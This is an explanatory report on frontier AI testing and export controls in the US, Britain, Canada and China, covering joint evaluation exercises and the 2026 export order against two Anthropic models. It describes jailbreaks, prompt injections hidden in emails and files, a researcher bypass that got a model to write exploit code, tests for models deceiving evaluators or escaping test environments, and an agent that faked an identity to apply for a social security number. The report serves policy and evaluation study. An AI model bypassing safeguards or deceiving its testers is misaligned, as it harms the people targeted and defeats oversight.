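# Export controls and international coordination on frontier AI testing: the United States, Britain, Canada and China

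## What are frontier AI tests and export controls, and who runs them?

Frontier AI testing checks the most capable AI models for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm. Export controls, a much older practice, require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. The United States, Britain, Canada and China each do some of both, mostly through separate offices. The two began to overlap when AI models became good enough at tasks such as breaking into computer systems for governments to start treating the models, and the chips that run them, as strategic goods.

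### Models and access to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a status it can lose within months. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, modify it and keep it indefinitely.

Most users of a frontier model never have a copy of its weights. They send questions over the internet to the developer's servers, either in an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. API access allows the developer to log what customers ask, add filters and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

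### What a government test examines

Government testers want to know what malicious users could do with a model, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and whether it stays within its instructions. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US Center), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on most of these points. The US Center published the details in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

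Cyber ability is the easiest to measure, because an attack either works or fails. One test gave each model 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for each. The model had to build the most powerful attack it could, and sixteen markers recorded how far it got, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 reached about 21% of the markers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

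Biological and chemical dangers are hard to score this way because a tester cannot carry out a model's plan to see whether it works. The US Center asked each model a private set of sensitive biology questions and graded whether it answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were right. The test therefore measured safeguards more than biological skill. GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models.

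Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filtering programs around it, which they can switch off for a trusted tester. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the US Center added a jailbreak, a form of words designed to get past refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building real attacks with no malicious purpose stated. A tester who ran only the first set would have greatly overestimated the model's safeguards. For an open-weight model, even a good result gives little assurance against determined misuse, because a user can remove the refusals from the weights entirely.

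Tests also cover what a model does as an agent, working through a long task with tools such as email or a web browser. The US Center set up a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks hijacked it sooner than it did the American models, but later than other open-weight models.

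Testers also check whether models break out of the sealed test environment, deceive the people examining them or take steps nobody asked for. Methods for testing these behaviors are less settled. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes made along the way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

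### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company is training a frontier model called Heron. For months, its engineers save working copies and try them out. Even at this stage, an outside tester with roughly an employee's access could check whether Heron had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed embedded evaluators of this kind. Neither American nor Chinese rules provide for them, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express (2026).

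After training ends but before the company adds safeguards, Heron will answer almost anything. Testers want this version for measuring raw ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers frequently give the US Center versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, which put the Center's total at more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

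API access to such a version is enough for many tests. The US Center measured the abilities of American models that way, with the outer filters off and the trained refusals still in place. Testing how easily a thief could retrain Heron to drop its refusals, or studying its internal workings, requires the weights themselves or deep access on the company's premises.

Once the company has added the safeguards, the tester needs a different version of Heron, the one the public will use, with its filters in place. The tester also needs enough time before the launch to attack this version and tell the company which safeguards failed. The company's own staff may already be using Heron in their daily work, and a test timed to the launch comes too late to prevent problems there.

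On release day, any researcher with an account can test Heron as sold. If the company published the weights instead, testers anywhere could examine the whole model, but the company could no longer recall it after a bad finding. Published weights gave the US Center fuller access to the Chinese models it tested than to the American ones. It downloaded complete copies of GLM-5.2 and models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from a public website and ran them on its own servers, but in that exercise it reached the American models only through an API.

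### How export controls work

Export controls apply to items, which can be products, software or technical knowledge. Under US law, an export is a transfer of an item out of the country, whether by shipping goods or emailing a file. A re-export is a later transfer from one foreign country to another. US rules can also cover re-exports, so a Malaysian company that has bought controlled American chips may need the US government's permission to resell them to China.

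If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The rule matters a good deal to AI companies because they recruit from all over the world.

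A licence is the government's permission for a transaction, often with conditions attached. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the destination, the user and the use. A chip that can be exported to Canada without a licence may need one for China. A company on the US government's list of restricted parties may need a licence for goods that other local companies can buy without one. Some uses, such as work on missiles or chemical weapons, also require a licence for items that otherwise don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the American system for civilian and dual-use goods, can also tell a single company by letter that a named item or transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it lets BIS act without first going through the slow process of publishing a general rule.

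Officials designed export controls with machine parts and blueprints in mind, and AI models fit them awkwardly. A model's weights look like software or technology, but an answer sent over an API looks more like a service, and it is much less obvious that the customer has received the item. The Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

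### The institutions

In the United States, the Commerce Department handles both export controls and frontier AI testing, through two bodies with very unequal powers. BIS can refuse licences and punish companies that ship without them. The US Center is a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it cannot make a company hand over a model. Its website describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the US Center into law and authorize its funding.

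The US Center is also small and has lately been unsettled. The Associated Press put the Center's funding at $10 million a year and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, the administration was planning to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politics could influence the Center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

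Its official name has also changed, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), so the new term covers the same systems.

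Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (the UK Institute), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government created it in 2023 without statutory powers, and its access to unreleased models has depended on developers' consent. The Associated Press comparison puts its budget at about eight times the US Center's, which works out at some $80 million a year. A separate unit in the trade department handles export licences.

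The Canadian AI Safety Institute (the Canadian Institute) is newer and does research rather than regulation. The federal government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. On 3 December 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced another $2 million for its work on cyber defence, Global News (2026) reported. The announcement came days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, issues export permits.

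Among the four countries' AI examiners, only the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has binding powers over the models themselves. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and the regulator can inspect training data and algorithms. These powers apply to public services, and Zhao observed that it may be unclear whether a company that only releases weights is providing one.

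China's standards committee TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) writes the technical guidance. The latest version of its non-binding AI safety framework lists models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments among the risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, is not a regulator but a network of Chinese research institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

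### Why testing and export control meet

A few American companies make most of the strongest models, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Analysts usually measure the gap indirectly, by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This works because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent figure. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the date they are measured. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November,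 and it grew only because time passed.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that these models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In October it found a lag of six to seven months for cyber ability alone. The UK Institute's cyber tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The US Center has tended to give longer estimates, and in April 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

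The US Center converts test scores to dates using a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and fits these numbers so that the chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It can then look for an American model with a similar θ. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

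Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, whose questions developers can see, and eight to ten months on private ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It scored 75% on a well-known public software test, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On a private one written by the US Center, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

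Journalists tend to base headlines on the public scores. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat two leading American models at front-end coding in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes then tested the model together and reported in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

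A fair estimate for the end of 2026 is three to four months overall and about half a year in cyber, counting only released models. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which are the models pre-release testing is meant to cover.

The American lead is months rather than years, so American officials have reason to care who gets access to an unreleased model, including foreign testers. If the model or the technology behind it is a controlled item, sending it to the UK Institute in London is an export, and letting a British evaluator study it in San Francisco may be a deemed export. Testing through the public API transfers very little technology. More thorough tests require the weights or a version without safeguards, which export officials would least want to leave the country.

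## What have the US, British and Canadian testing bodies done together?

The American and British bodies have tested models together since 2024, including two American models before their release. Canada has worked with them mostly through an international network, whose members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Those exercises were mainly about testing methods. They also produced some results about the models, but the more useful finding was how easily competent teams can get different scores for the same model.

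### From Bletchley to an international network

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China joined the United States, Britain and Canada in signing a declaration that promised, in general terms, cooperation on AI risks. Practical work on testing began among allies the next spring. On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum agreeing to align their test methods, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. In May the UK Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart, which Canada formally launched six months later.

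The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

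### Claude and o1 before release

In late 2024 the US Center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK Institute got early access to two American models. They examined each model in the same period, told the developer what they had found before the launch, and published the results together in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each body used its own tasks, so neither was checking the other's figures.

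In the cyber tests, a second tester added private challenges to the public ones. The American team used 40 public hacking challenges. The British team had 47, of which 32 were private, and reported scores for those it rated at "cybersecurity apprentice" level. Both teams compared the new model with several existing ones.

| Model and tester | New model solved | Best comparison model solved |
|---|---|---|
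| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Britain | 36% | 29% |
| o1, US | 45% | 35% |
| o1, Britain | 36% | 46% |

The American results suggested that o1 had moved ahead at hacking, but the British results suggested the opposite. This is partly because the American set contained three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. The samples were also small. Claude's shortfall in the American test was one challenge out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

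The comparison models' scores also changed. In November no model in the British cyber test scored above 36% at apprentice level, but in December one of the same four models scored 46%. In an American test of how well an agent could improve another machine-learning model, Claude averaged 57% in November, but in December the best of the comparison models, which included Claude, averaged 49%. The institutes don't explain the changes in their summaries. The most likely reason is a change in the software around the models, since both teams had to adjust their prompts and add error recovery after o1 had trouble calling tools.

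The two bodies also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. The American team used public jailbreaks, the British team used both public and private ones, and both usually succeeded. The American team also published biology results for both models, which performed about as well as existing models on multiple-choice research questions and better when they had specialist software. The British team did not publish its biology findings for either model.

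### Three teams, one model

In the network's first exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024, several teams ran the same benchmarks on the same model, which had not happened in the tests of Claude and o1. American, British and Singaporean researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and met weekly to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the work. The researchers chose old benchmarks that strong models already did well on, because they wanted to study the testing process.

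On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But the Singaporean team measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, the British team at 94.8% and the American team at 96.4%. The teams swapped code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let its reasoning run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

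The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Scores are F1 values, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This time the teams wrote their prompts differently on purpose. The American team got 82.7 with detailed instructions that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it spent longer tuning its prompts. The Singaporean team got 77.5 with basic instructions and four examples, and the British team got 73.3 with basic instructions and no examples. The American and British teams each reported a margin of error of 0.4 points or less, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. The margins covered only random variation within one method, not the much larger effect of the choice of method.

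Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team used English examples of step-by-step reasoning for every language, which may explain part of the gap.

### Ten languages

The members published their second exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. One strand, led by Singapore and Japan, tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The teams started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 translations in nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.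 For some languages, they translated only part of the set.

Singapore tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes checked the grades. The published scores come from a single run per language, although Singapore had first tried repeated runs in English and Japanese and found the results consistent enough.

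The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In jailbreak tests in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Privacy was an exception, with weaker safeguards in English than in other languages.

The automated grader was much less reliable in some languages than in others. Native speakers disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the prompt was a question about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in, and the grader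 passed the answer.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the other strand, on hacking, which Britain led. The UK Institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The model attempted each challenge ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 runs. The Institute also gave the model 13,000 prompts from a private French benchmark, ten times each, for a total of 130,000 runs. The American team only commented on the analysis.

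After the trouble in the pilot, the members agreed on prompts and settings in advance and all used the same tool, Inspect, which the UK Institute had built. They reported that this saved a lot of time when comparing logs. Their summary gives no success rates for the hacking tests.

### Agents

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which covered agents. The other nine members published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full.

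Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams adapted tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. This gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. Still others were easy to mishandle, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

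Singapore ran the tests once in each language on two models. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent could also fail by doing a harmless task badly, which happened on about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Two other models graded the results. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

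Translation caused problems the teams hadn't met when testing chat answers. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the simulated tool that looked it up, the tool would fail whatever the model did. Some agents also showed signs of recognising the simulation. One created a false identity and applied for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

Britain again led the hacking strand. The UK Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 challenges. Although the Americans were absent, the Cybench software came from the US Center. All three teams started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time.

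Most changes to the test settings made little difference, which surprised the researchers. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect. On Cybench, model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened model E's results and barely affected model F's. (The UK Institute's shorter web summary swaps the two models by mistake.) The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings.

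Chance also affected the results. On InterCode, model E solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and model F did so with 57%. A tester who gave each model only one try could easily have misjudged what it could do. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the second five added little. In *International joint testing exercise*, the UK Institute also reported that the models had met faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

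### What joint testing added

Joint testing helped most clearly in the pilot. An accuracy of 89.9% is plausible for a strong model on school maths, and Singapore's team could have published it in good faith. The team found the fault because two others had tested the same model on the same questions and got higher scores. The reading test then showed that a score with a narrow margin of error can still be unreliable. One careful institute could have discovered this by trying several prompts, but separate teams make different choices without planning to.

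No single institute had all the native speakers needed, either. Without them, the members would probably not have known that the automated grader was wrong on nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers. Hiring translators would not always have been enough for Britain or the United States, because judging an answer often took knowledge of local law and customs as well.

The case for joint testing is weaker in the hacking strand of the third exercise. One well-funded institute could have varied the temperature and token limits alone, since that takes only computing power and staff time. Sharing the work made it cheaper and spread skills among the institutes, which is useful but is a different benefit from finding errors.

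Efficiency and independence are also in some tension. In the pilot, the teams worked separately and then had to spend time explaining their disagreements. Later they agreed on the settings first, and a lead institute usually ran the main tests. That makes results easier to compare, but a fault in the shared software or the lead's set-up would now affect everyone's figures in the same way. The Japanese and Australian repeat tests in the second exercise were a partial safeguard, as was having three institutes start from the same baseline in the third.

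None of the network's reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The members also warned against reading their second exercise as a judgement on whether any system was fit for release. The American and British bodies' joint work has mattered more before launches, because Anthropic and OpenAI received the test findings while they could still act on them. The summaries of those two tests do not mention any change that followed. OpenAI has since said that its voluntary work with the two bodies led to real security improvements, including stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

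The two bodies kept working together in 2026, including on the cyber tests of Kimi K3. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* said the institute was working with the US government and the developers.

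### Canada's part

Canada has contributed language skills and analysis rather than test runs. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published records of all three network exercises and noted what each institute had done. Their findings for the three countries come to this:

| Exercise | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Co-led and ran tests | Co-led and ran tests | No role recorded |
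| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Commented on the hacking analysis | Led and ran the hacking tests | Translated, graded and analysed Cantonese and Farsi |
| Agents, July 2025 | Did not take part | Led the hacking strand and ran tests | Translated, graded and analysed Farsi; analysed hacking transcripts |

Canada and Kenya are the only members with no recorded model runs in any exercise. Because Canada is rich, Adan and colleagues conclude that national income doesn't explain the division of work. They could not tell from the documents whether Canada chose this role. They caution that the reports may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, so a country with no recorded runs may still have run models.

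The Cantonese work shows why this kind of contribution is difficult. Canadian researchers used machine translation to start translating 48 prompts from Japanese and 100 from English. The software kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of the text. The team then judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer worked as tests. One was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The Canadians urged the network to settle such questions of place and law before the next exercise.

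They found the automated grader to be the weakest part of the process. It passed answers that encouraged wrongdoing if they contained no detailed steps, and it misjudged which personal information was already public. The models were no more likely to fail in Cantonese than in English, though they often failed on different prompts in the two languages.

### Guidance and a renewed partnership in 2026

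The network has spent 2026 on guidance. Adan and colleagues, whose search ran to October, found no joint exercise after the one on agents. Members met in Seoul alongside a major machine-learning conference and completed their first best-practice document for outside testers. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the question, keeping results comparable, adjusting the set-up until the model performs as well as it can, and keeping logs good enough to trace errors. The UK Institute announced the document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) and said further guidance would concentrate on agents.

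The Canadian Institute contributed an essay on what testers should tell each other. It argued that they should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as chemical and biological datasets or details of jailbreaks. Withholding test questions also keeps them out of future models' training data.

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership when Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, visited London. Two days earlier the Telegraph had reported that Washington had dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from the UK Institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

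The text of the renewal, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), contains commitments of different strength. The two governments agreed to:

- share more information on AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate;
- hold regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods;
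- work together on interoperable standards, so that good security practices can win recognition and wide use, and choose priorities for later work on international standards.

The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, already has channels for sharing secrets. The two institutes could use them to discuss findings that neither would publish, such as the biology results the UK Institute withheld in 2024. In June 2026 Britain and Canada used the alliance's cyber security partnership to jointly call on organisations to act on AI-related cyber risks.

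The governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They set no date or budget for either and named no models. The United States and Britain had already agreed in their 2024 memorandum to explore staff exchanges. Coordinated evaluations would be the bigger change for Canada, if they go ahead and Canadian researchers run some of the tests.

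## Can export control law restrict access to an AI model?

In June 2026 the US government used export control law to force two AI models off the market for 18 days. It withdrew the order before any court ruled on it. The law probably lets the government control a model's weights. It is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, but the order depended on that interpretation for nearly everyone it affected.

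### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking tasks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved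 the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a narrower way around the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of this. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

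Anthropic now needed an individual licence before it could export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted that wording from a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

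Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans in the United States, who could legally have gone on using both models. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.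 Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result and tested only one technique, but outsiders can repeat the comparison. If the result holds, the order kept very little from attackers.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which lifted the licence requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control, so on the letter's wording Anthropic's foreign engineers could go back to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

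Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access returned the next day. The withdrawal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

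Anthropic's own list of promises was more specific. It said it would:

- give government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with company staff to help;
- notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing;
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

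The technical fix was an improved filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers from the US Center, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the order. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

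It is not clear whether the US Center had examined the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the first letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that the US Center was the part of the department that assessed models.

### Three people send a prompt

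Suppose a British tester at the UK Institute in London, a Canadian Anthropic employee in San Francisco and a customer in Shanghai each want to send the model a prompt. The letters imposed requirements on Anthropic in these cases.

| User | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tester in London | Licence for either model | Licence for either model | No licence |
| Canadian employee in San Francisco | Licence for either model | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
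| Chinese customer in Shanghai | Licence for either model | Licence for either model | No licence |

The prompts from London and Shanghai would be ordinary exports, while the Canadian's would be a deemed export to Canada. She would need no licence if she had a green card. An American working in London might have needed one, because the letter covered any foreign destination as well as any foreigner.

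HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* also lists re-exports and transfers within a single foreign country as needing a licence. A British tester could therefore have needed one to share the model with a colleague in Paris or in the next office.

An official of an allied government's testing body was therefore in the same position as the customer in Shanghai, even though that body had examined Fable 5 only weeks earlier. The British tester remained in that position after 26 June because, by Anthropic's description, the organisations on the approved list were American. The last column covers only these letters, and other export rules still applied, for instance to a customer on the US list of restricted parties.

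### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and the order fits neither of them well.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the commerce secretary place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, including by an "is informed" letter. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Under the statute, the power applies to technology that federal agencies have identified through a joint process. That process must include a public comment period, and the agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad and how controls would affect its development in the United States.

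Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter on 18 June whether the department had gone through the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global reported. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. That describes how BIS normally works, but it doesn't explain how these models became an identified technology under section 4817, unless the agencies had identified them earlier.

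The same section also bars the secretary from using this power on anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title of US law, which protects "informational materials" from sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export regulations lack this limit, which is true in general, but Congress wrote it into the provision Lutnick cited. If a court classed a model or its answers as informational materials, it would have to rule that the secretary cannot use this power on them.

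The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for specific exports of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will end up using it. Theectional text names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with two groups of heavily restricted countries. Britain and Canada are not among them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for finding a risk, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

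The government could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in London, so a control that stopped at China's border would be easy to get around. This is a decent reason to vet foreign customers, but it is harder to apply to an Anthropic engineer from Toronto. BIS has more often used "is informed" letters to stop chip exports to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

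Both provisions also apply only to the export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item. The government can require a licence for these activities, but it can't use the provisions to classify another activity as an export.

### Is a model "technology"?

US export law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology, though the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". An AI model's weights are the best candidate for technology under this definition. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the actual technology item.

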